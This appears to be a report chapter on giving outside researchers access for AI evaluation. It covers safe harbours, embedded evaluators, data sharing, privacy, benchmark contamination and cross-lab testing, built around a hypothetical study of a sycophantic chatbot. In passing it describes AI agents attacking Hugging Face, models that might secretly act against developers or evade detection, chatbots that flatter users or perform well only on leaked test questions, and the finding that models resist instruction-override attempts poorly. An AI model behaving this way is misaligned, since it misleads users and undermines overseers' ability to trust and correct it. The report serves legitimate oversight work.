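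*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two commitments for developers. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. The technical commitment protects the same researchers from losing their accounts. To provide this protection, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or give reasons for each suspension and allow an appeal. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

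One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. The legal commitment does not protect anyone who causes harm or ignores the disclosure rules, and the developer can still sue them. The technical commitment is harder to design, because the developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the activity is under way. Approving researchers in advance helps, but a developer that does this alone can favour sympathetic ones, so Longpre and colleagues wanted independent bodies to share the task.

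Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI clarified that its legal protection for security researchers extends to academic research on model safety, although the boundaries remained vague. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid selected researchers for finding ways around safeguards. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes, published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that its clients can adopt.

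The EU code goes further by directing signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet its conditions, such as leaving users' data alone and following the developer's disclosure procedure. In the United States, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office declined to recommend it in 2024, partly because the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms. For example, the exemption would not have required a company to restore a suspended account.

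The flattery contract has the same gap. Its fifth clause rules out legal action over agreed tests but does not mention suspension. The annex should list the research accounts, exempt them from automatic bans, and name an employee who can restore a suspended account within a day.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access

Large companies can lose access too. On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API that week. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

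Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of the terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. It called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

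The two companies had tested each other's models for their joint exercise earlier that summer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the withdrawal was unrelated and concerned a different team. The dispute still exposed a difficulty for any programme with rival developers. Comparing two models' coding ability can serve safety research and product development equally well, and the company that supplies access cannot easily see how a rival uses the results. A programme can reduce the risk by setting up separate accounts for the joint tests, with named users and a written purpose, and by agreeing a notice period for withdrawing access that applies even during a commercial dispute.

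Partners who have no dispute may still have unequal access. In the flattery study, the developer might give a helpful-only model to the public institute but refuse to give it to the university, for example because the institute has better security. The university's researchers would then put their names to findings they cannot check. They could write their own analysis code and have the institute run it. The report should state which partner saw the evidence for each finding.

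When several developers take part, it also helps to ask each of them for the same access and information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), every participating developer provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Without a common request, a developer that disclosed more could look riskier than one that disclosed less.

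### Evaluators inside the company

The flattery study can begin with a product that is already public, but safety evaluators often need to start earlier. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is too late for some of the gravest risks, which can arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot test through an API. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. A test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this behaviour because it arose much earlier in development.

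In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

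The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a broader commitment, which Anthropic summarises as working with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could do that without giving anyone employee-like access. OpenAI has presented its pilots as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but maintains that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised.

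Anthropic began with six METR evaluators in October 2026 (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR had different levels of access for two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under earlier terms and had only the internal version of the report. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the evaluators also saw extensive other non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

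Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI announced its four pilots in November. Two months earlier it had set out what it wanted outsiders to examine, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The list included its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company manages the risks of an activity adequately, and its safeguards, which assessors would test with grey-box access. The pilots divide the work as follows:

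- Apollo Research will examine whether a model could secretly act against the wishes of the people who built it, and whether OpenAI would notice. One of the claims it will check is that models have not attempted this during internal use.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. It sets its own priorities within that run.
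- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed public terms and is the source for the table's Transluce entries. The entries for OpenAI's other assessors come from Mowshowitz.

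| Term | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Intended to be ongoing, from October 2026 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Apollo: six |
| Material | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Apollo: selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. METR: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run. Transluce: a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases. Goodfire: model internals |
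| Who approves the staff | Anthropic chose METR, and says that evaluators need expertise and independence | Transluce: OpenAI, which may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Who pays | METR's funders support its risk assessments | Transluce: takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Disputes | METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted its report | Transluce: first its contact at OpenAI, then executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which it can also approach directly |

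OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment does not depend on the results, but Transluce chose to refuse it. The approval of staff is more delicate. A developer has good reason to screen people who will see unreleased models, but if it can reject them without explanation, it can also keep out critics. Transluce's terms list the subjects on which OpenAI can screen, so Transluce at least has grounds to challenge a rejection based on anything else.

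### Whether OpenAI's access is "employee-level"

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes one of the restrictions on Apollo: if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, where ordinary employees learn much of what is going on.

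Assessors choose which documents to request partly from what people tell them, so it matters whether staff can reach them without going through the company. An engineer who knows that a monitoring system failed for a week may keep quiet if the only way to tell the assessors is through the company. The assessors could then study every record they requested and still conclude that the monitoring worked.

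Three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, raise a similar concern in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dispute, but if they are right that their former colleagues are now afraid, a wider list of approved employees would not be enough to get people to speak openly.

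Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments.

There is a reasonable case for granting access in stages. *Expanding External Access* recommends giving evaluators only the information they need for their role, as auditors get in other industries, and warns that developers may lack staff who know how to set up the protections. A small pilot limits the damage if those protections fail and can also produce evidence about what was missing. Transluce may request more access as it works, and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or refused and how those decisions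 affected its conclusions. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the details are not final.

The case for staged access is stronger for model weights than for conversations with employees. A leaked checkpoint could be copied indefinitely, which justifies caution. But the employees whom assessors want to question already work in the building, and the assessors are already bound by confidentiality terms. Altman's promise also did not mention stages, so the critics are right that the pilots do not yet fulfil it.

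A developer that voluntarily grants researchers employee-level access can still end it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges objects to Anthropic's arrangement with METR because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The flattery researchers have a little more protection, since their contract obliges the developer to give notice.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedded evaluators, also has a general standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted in *Expanding External Access*.

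This rule ties access to the question under study, but people can disagree about what access is sufficient. *Expanding External Access* notes that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, and offers its three levels to fill that gap. A common standard can still reduce negotiation between a developer and its evaluators. It also gives them a shared format for reporting, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

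The flattery researchers could write their annex in the same way, with the access that each question requires:

- How often the chatbot flatters: research accounts on the public product, exempt from automatic suspension.
- Under what conditions: an API with a pinned version and the product's own instructions.
- When in training the flattery appeared: checkpoints from before and after each stage.
- Why it persists: usage records, and interviews with employees whom the researchers choose.

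If the developer refuses to share the checkpoints, the partners should drop the question about training from the study before they sign, and record the refusal in the final report.

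## Sharing conversations, transcripts and test questions

The annex to the flattery contract lists what the researchers may see. It also has to specify what they may copy, keep and publish, and no single rule suits everything they collect. Users' conversations contain private details, and a careless release could expose the people who wrote them. Test questions seldom endanger anyone, but they lose their value once a developer has trained a model on them. Test transcripts would help other researchers straight away, although a few might also help someone misuse the chatbot.

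### Facebook and Social Science One

An ambitious attempt to give outside researchers access to a company's user data began in April 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, explain that earlier attempts had failed because companies would not give the same researcher both full access to their data and the freedom to publish without approval. Employees and consultants had full access but needed approval to publish, while outside academics could publish freely but lacked full access.

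One proposal was to split full access to a company's information and the freedom to publish between separate groups of academics. A commission of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, see everything relevant and give up the right to publish from it. Other researchers would apply for selected data and publish without the company's approval. The commission would vouch for the data and would have to tell the public if the company broke its promises.

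King and Persily founded Social Science One to try this with Facebook. Charities contributed 11 million dollars, according to Science's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook's Role In Political Discourse* (2020). The founders expected preparing the data to take about two months, but it took twenty. In August 2019 the 83 funded scholars still had only part of the promised data, according to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019). The funders gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest. Facebook missed the deadline, and the Hewlett Foundation and the other funders let the grant programme end that year. The Social Science Research Council, which managed the grants, still paid the researchers in full.

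In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily attribute most of the delay to how Facebook interpreted European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The company sometimes held that these barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but conceded that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine. The company also had to build much of the necessary software and get its own departments to agree.

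In February 2020, Facebook released a data set that counted views, clicks and shares, by age, gender and country, for 38 million web addresses that users had each shared publicly more than 100 times. It added random noise to the counts to hide individuals. Facebook kept only a limited right to review papers based on the data, to make sure that they did not accidentally release confidential or user data (Facebook, 2020).

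In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, noticed that the data Facebook had given researchers did not match Facebook's own published report on widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that researchers had by then used the data in numerous studies over two years.

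Allen, Mobius, Rothschild and Watts could measure the error's effect because they had just published a comparison of the data set with a representative panel of internet users. In December 2018, false news made up 2.5 per cent of clicks from Facebook in the panel and 10 per cent in Facebook's data set. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the data set's figure fell to 7 per cent after Facebook corrected the error. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against the suspicion that the company had planned it. Most of the remaining gap came from the threshold of 100 public shares, because people are more likely to share false news publicly. Facebook had disclosed that threshold from the start, but it distorted this result more than the hidden error did.

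The arrangement protected the researchers' freedom to publish better than it protected the quality of their data. A commission with confidential access existed partly to vouch for the data, but an outsider discovered the omission by comparing two sources. A joint programme should plan such a comparison before the analysis starts. Meta used a different method for its 2020 US election study, in which academics designed the analyses and Meta's own employees ran them.

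### What differential privacy costs

Facebook's noise followed a method called differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Take two data sets that are identical except for one person's data. The method requires that, for any set of possible results S,

P(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the person),

and the same with the two data sets exchanged. The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means stronger protection and more noise. With ε = 0.5, one person's data can make a result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely.

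Suppose the developer of the flattering chatbot counts the users who showed it a poem and came back the next day. Each user adds at most 1 to the count. A standard way to protect them is to add to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one user can add divided by the budget, which here is 1/0.5 = 2. The noise then lies between −6 and +6 about 95 per cent of the time.

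If 10,000 users came back, an error of 6 would be 0.06 per cent, too small to notice. If only 5 came back, perhaps because the developer counted only speakers of a rare language, the published figure could easily be 0 or 11. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had won back almost nobody or about ten users.

Each count also needs more noise when researchers ask for many counts. If the same users may appear in ten counts that share a budget of 0.5, each count gets 0.05, and the scale of its noise rises from 2 to 20. A user with 50 conversations adds 50 to a count of conversations, so hiding everything about that user would take noise of scale 100. Counting users instead of conversations avoids this problem. Facebook set its noise to hide single actions, such as one person's share of one link, which takes less noise than hiding a person's whole activity.

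Analysing noisy data as if they were exact can produce wrong conclusions as well as imprecise ones. Evans and King (2022) write in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that the noise can weaken a relationship, exaggerate it or reverse its direction. They provide corrections for averages and for linear regression, a common method of relating one variable to others. The corrected results have larger margins of error, and King and Persily compare using them to working with a large sample instead of the full data.

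No correction can recover small groups from records that have had noise added, and these groups may matter most in a study of flattery. A few hundred users in a mental-health crisis could suffer more from an over-agreeable chatbot than a million users who want help with a recipe. To study such small groups, researchers have to analyse the original records in a protected environment and add noise only to the results they take out.

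### Conversations that users agree to share

Researchers can also ask people for their conversations directly. The best-known collection is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public website. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that visitors had to agree twice, the second time to a plain notice that their data might be made public. *WildChat* (2024) reports that the creators removed personal details and released 1,039,785 conversations. They replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes, but warned that these codes, combined with browser details, could still let someone link conversations from the same person.

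People who want a free chatbot without an account are an unusual group. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research showing that heavy users are more common in WildChat than in a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024) says that free access without an account may also attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. A flattery rate measured in WildChat might therefore be too high or too low for other chatbot users.

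A later version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, has sudden jumps in daily traffic that probably do not come from ordinary conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. The study also used Bing Copilot records, which cannot be released, and repeated its analyses on WildChat so that others could check at least those results. A joint programme can likewise run its main analysis on confidential records and repeat it on a public collection.

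In data donation, volunteers export their own chat histories and give them to researchers, who get real conversations without the developer's help. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated their complete ChatGPT histories. A program searched the text for names, places and telephone numbers and replaced them with neutral labels.

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, because someone who mentions a rare illness, a small employer and a recent divorce may still be easy to recognise. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) concludes that deleting identifying words is not enough, and that researchers also have to limit access and collect less. Donors can consent only for themselves, but their conversations may describe a spouse or a patient who never consented.

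Promises to delete data on request conflict with promises of anonymity. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, and told donors in advance that their histories could not be deleted later. Keeping a list matching donors to histories would have allowed deletion, but anyone who stole the list could have identified every donor. A reasonable compromise is to store the list separately for a month, honour deletion requests during that time, and then destroy the list.

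### Published usage figures and Article 40

Several developers now publish summaries of how people use their products. Anthropic's Clio system uses a model to summarise and group conversations, then drops groups with too few users. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and academic economists used automated classifiers to sort messages so that no researcher had to read them. These summaries reveal little about individuals, but the company chooses the categories, and outsiders cannot recalculate the figures.

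The choice of categories has left a gap. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 developers. It found more public information than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but not about how often harms and serious incidents occur. The flattery researchers could learn from such documents how many people ask for feedback on their writing, but probably not how many of them get undeserved praise.

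European law may force some developers to share more data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

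The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the two rights in the article. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, and researchers from nonprofit organisations may use it as well as academics. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which researchers can get only if they belong to a research institution, are independent of commercial interests, study systemic risks in the EU and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides on the application and may require the researchers to work in a secure environment. A company cannot refuse simply because the data are commercially valuable.

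Neither right clearly covers ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Paragraph 12 hardly helps, since private chats are not public. Access under paragraph 4 depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), citing Politico in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of an election, where a request for the names of local candidates probably falls under the act but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that such conversations could be included, because OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service and the chat function is arguably one.

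The Commission's reasoning might have settled the matter, but the Commission had not yet published its decision when the legal scholar Mast (2026) commented two days later in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. Mast expects other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users. Until regulators or courts rule on a request, researchers should count on data about search results and cited sources, and treat everything else as uncertain.

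They should also allow plenty of time, because the regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to send an approved request to the company, and can extend that. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that remain. But in a decision against the social network X, the Commission found that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or ban automated data collection by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using paragraph 4 to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

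The invented chatbot has only several million users, far below the threshold. Its researchers have to rely on their contract and on donors.

### Why test questions lose their value

Contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. A contaminated model may answer from memory, so its score no longer predicts how it will do on new questions. In the flattery study, the chatbot might learn the 500 questions with their correct answers and stop giving in to users only on those questions. The measured rate could fall from 15 per cent to 4 per cent while the chatbot flattered users just as much on everything else.

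Some test authors publish their questions with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to filter the files out of training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file. Filtering works only if developers cooperate and nobody copies the questions without the string.

A safer approach is to divide the questions at random into a published set and a secret, held-out set. If a model does much better on the published questions, contamination is a likely explanation, and the held-out score is still usable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute for the government network, recommends this approach and suggests that impartial outsiders keep the secret questions. It warns that a small held-out set is not enough, since developers can use the published questions to generate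 similar ones for training.

Testing a model through the developer's own service sends the questions to the developer's servers, even if researchers store the question file securely. Researchers therefore need a written commitment that the developer will not train on traffic from their accounts, and preferably that it will delete the traffic after a fixed time.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

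In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, presented FrontierMath as a set of several hundred unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until around that date that OpenAI had supported the work.

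In January 2025 a contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed that a contract had prevented Epoch from naming the funder until around the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not named the laboratory. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

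OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a held-out set. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems but would not receive the solutions to about 50 of them.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 per cent of the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or better supporting software in its December test, and that the two tests used different selections of problems, so the result does not show that OpenAI had trained on them. The secrecy was still harmful, because people who wanted to trust the December score had to take the word of a company that owned the test. A contributor who objects to working for an AI developer also cannot avoid doing so without knowing who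 pays.

The flattery contract has a similar weakness. Its fourth clause makes all three partners owners of the test questions and lets each use them in later research. The developer could read "research" to include training its next model. The partners should change the clause so that the university and the institute own the questions, and the developer may use only the published ones and may not train on them.

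### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers can also gain an advantage without seeing any secret questions. On the ranking site Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The company behind the site, LMArena, shares some of these data with developers, who also see the prompts their own models receive. Developers can use both to learn what the site's voters like.

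In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere and several universities, estimated that OpenAI had received about 20 per cent of the site's data and Google about 19 per cent, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30 per cent. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, since some versions will score above their real level by chance.

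LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors and undercounted open models. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. It also objected that ArenaHard is a separate set of 500 fixed prompts with a model as judge, so doing better on it does not show that a model would do better with human voters. It was open to changing how often the site showed each model.

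Cohere had its own models in the ranking, so it had an interest in the dispute. LMArena is right that the experiment did not measure rankings on the site itself. But an offer to everyone can still favour the companies with the most models and staff, so LMArena's reply about equal treatment does not address the complaint about unequal data. If a second developer joins the flattery study, both companies should receive the same sample questions on the same day, and the report should include every version either company submitted.

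### When to release results

At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed that its laboratories would release stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters within 24 hours, in public databases where anyone, including rivals, could use them without restriction. The rule stopped laboratories from holding data back to gain an advantage, let those in different countries avoid sequencing the same region twice, and made it harder for companies to patent the raw sequence.

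The rule disadvantaged the people who produced the data, since others could analyse the data and publish first. Participants at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in January 2003 kept rapid release but agreed that, in return, users would cite the producers and let them publish the first analysis of the whole data set. Producers would announce what they planned to analyse, and funders would support both the production and the release. The agreement relied on courtesy and the attention of journal editors, and it set no firm deadline for ending the producers' priority.

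A developer can change a chatbot in response to a published test, whereas publishing a DNA sequence does not alter it. Releasing transcripts within a day would also expose the held-out test questions they contain. Rapid exchange between the two research teams would make their errors less independent.

The Canadian institute's post proposes openness by default. Evaluators should always state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They may withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons, methods that defeat a model's safeguards, and test questions at risk of contamination. When they withhold a data set, they should still explain how they built and checked it, if possible with invented examples.

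How much the evaluators release also depends on who receives it. The post distinguishes between the public, the developer, and trusted bodies such as government institutes. The developer may need full details of a weakness to repair it. This is more practical than choosing between publishing everything and nothing, but the evaluators must still judge who can be trusted and how much of a test to hold back. The institute calls the second question unresolved.

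### A data plan for the flattery study

The partners could add the following plan to their annex.

| Material | Who may use it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records and users' conversations | Named researchers, in a secure environment that the institute supervises | Counts with added noise |
| Histories from 200 donors | The university and the institute | Summary results |
| 150 published test questions | Everyone | All of them, with a canary string |
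| 350 held-out questions | The university and the institute | A description and invented examples |
| Test transcripts | Both research teams, after both have finished | Those for the published questions, with the final report |

The donors provide a check against an error like Facebook's. With the donors' permission, the researchers look for each donor's account in the developer's records before removing the identifying details. If the records left out 5 per cent of users at random, the chance of finding all 200 donors would be 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 10,000. The researchers' own accounts would be a poor substitute, because the developer knows which ones they are. The check could still miss an omission that affects only people who never volunteer as donors.

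For the usage records, the partners set a total privacy budget of 1 and divide it equally among 20 planned counts, so each has a budget of 0.05. Every user adds at most 1 to each count. The noise added to each count therefore has a scale of 20 and is no more than 60 in either direction about 95 per cent of the time. The partners do not publish a count if its noisy value is below 600, because the noise could change it by more than a tenth. Researchers can still study smaller groups inside the secure environment and describe their findings in words if a second person checks the text for details that could identify someone.

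The chatbot answers about 80 per cent of the questions correctly when the user states no opinion, so roughly 120 published and 280 held-out questions can be used to measure flattery. If the flattery rate is near 15 per cent, a gap of about 8 percentage points between the two sets would be hard to explain by chance. The published set is small because the partners want to keep using the held-out questions after the first report.

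Each team stores its transcripts within 24 hours in a date-stamped archive that the other team cannot open until both have finished. This preserves the Bermuda rule's protection against quietly dropping an unwelcome result, without letting one team influence the other. When the archive opens, the developer receives the transcripts for the published questions and only the scores for the rest, and under the changed fourth clause it must delete the held-out questions that its servers received during the tests.

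## Running the same tests on the same systems

The university and the institute now have a common set of questions and access to one fixed version of the chatbot. Each team could run the test on its own computers and compare the results. Matching results would give readers more confidence in the flattery rate. If the results differed, the partners would need to know whether the difference came from chance, the teams' software or the way they scored the answers. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to repeat one another's experiments.

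### One protocol in many laboratories

When a second laboratory fails to reproduce an experiment's result, the original researchers can object that the second team changed the procedure or recruited different people. The Many Labs projects tested that explanation by having dozens of teams follow the same procedure. In the first, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects in one computerised session, using 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. One of the effects was anchoring, in which people's estimate of a quantity shifts towards a number they have just seen. Ten effects appeared again, one had weak support and two did not appear. The results differed much more between effects than between sites.

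In the larger *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues tested 28 effects in 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Experts reviewed the procedures before data collection began, and each site tested about half of the effects. Fifteen of the 28 were statistically significant in the original direction. The median effect size was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

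To measure how much sites differed, the researchers estimated τ, the standard deviation of an effect across sites after allowing for chance. If an effect averages 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the effect lies between about 0.3 and 0.7 at 95 per cent of sites. In *Many Labs 2*, τ exceeded 0.2 for only one effect and was around 0.1 for eight others. Effects that failed to replicate usually did so at nearly every site, so differences between laboratories could not explain most of the failures.

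Two AI laboratories can test an identical model, whereas psychologists have to recruit new participants at each site. If the laboratories' results differ by more than chance, the difference must come from how they ran or scored the test, and they can record both. Agreement between laboratories still doesn't show that the questions were good.

### The government network's first two exercises

The international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models together.

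| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two in each strand, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and data-leak strand |
| Main scoring | Comparison with known answers | One judge model and human raters | Two judge models and human raters; known answers for cybersecurity |
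| Judge models' disagreement with human raters | Not measured | Above 5% in six languages, at most 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B because its weights are public and each institute could run it independently. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points.

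According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on output length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. If a limit cuts off the reasoning too early, the software marks a problem wrong that the model might have solved. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the British 94.8 and the American 96.4.

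The British and American teams got different scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, because they deliberately prompted the model differently. Neither team gave it examples. The British team gave basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The published margins of error were 0.4 points or less because they covered only chance variation. Since the American team changed two things at once, it is unclear from the scores whether the reasoning or the instructions helped more.

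In the third test, the US institute compared the model's performance in 14 languages and found it strongest in English and much weaker in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have contributed to the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and the next exercise focused on languages.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports two main changes. For the cybersecurity tests, the members agreed on the prompts in advance, which saved time later. For the language tests, Singapore ran all ten languages, which removed most differences in software. Institutes whose staff knew a language rated the answers in it, so comparisons between languages now depended partly on different raters' standards. Australia and Japan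 also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese runs on their own systems.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests in full. The institutes used about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. On average, human raters found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions.

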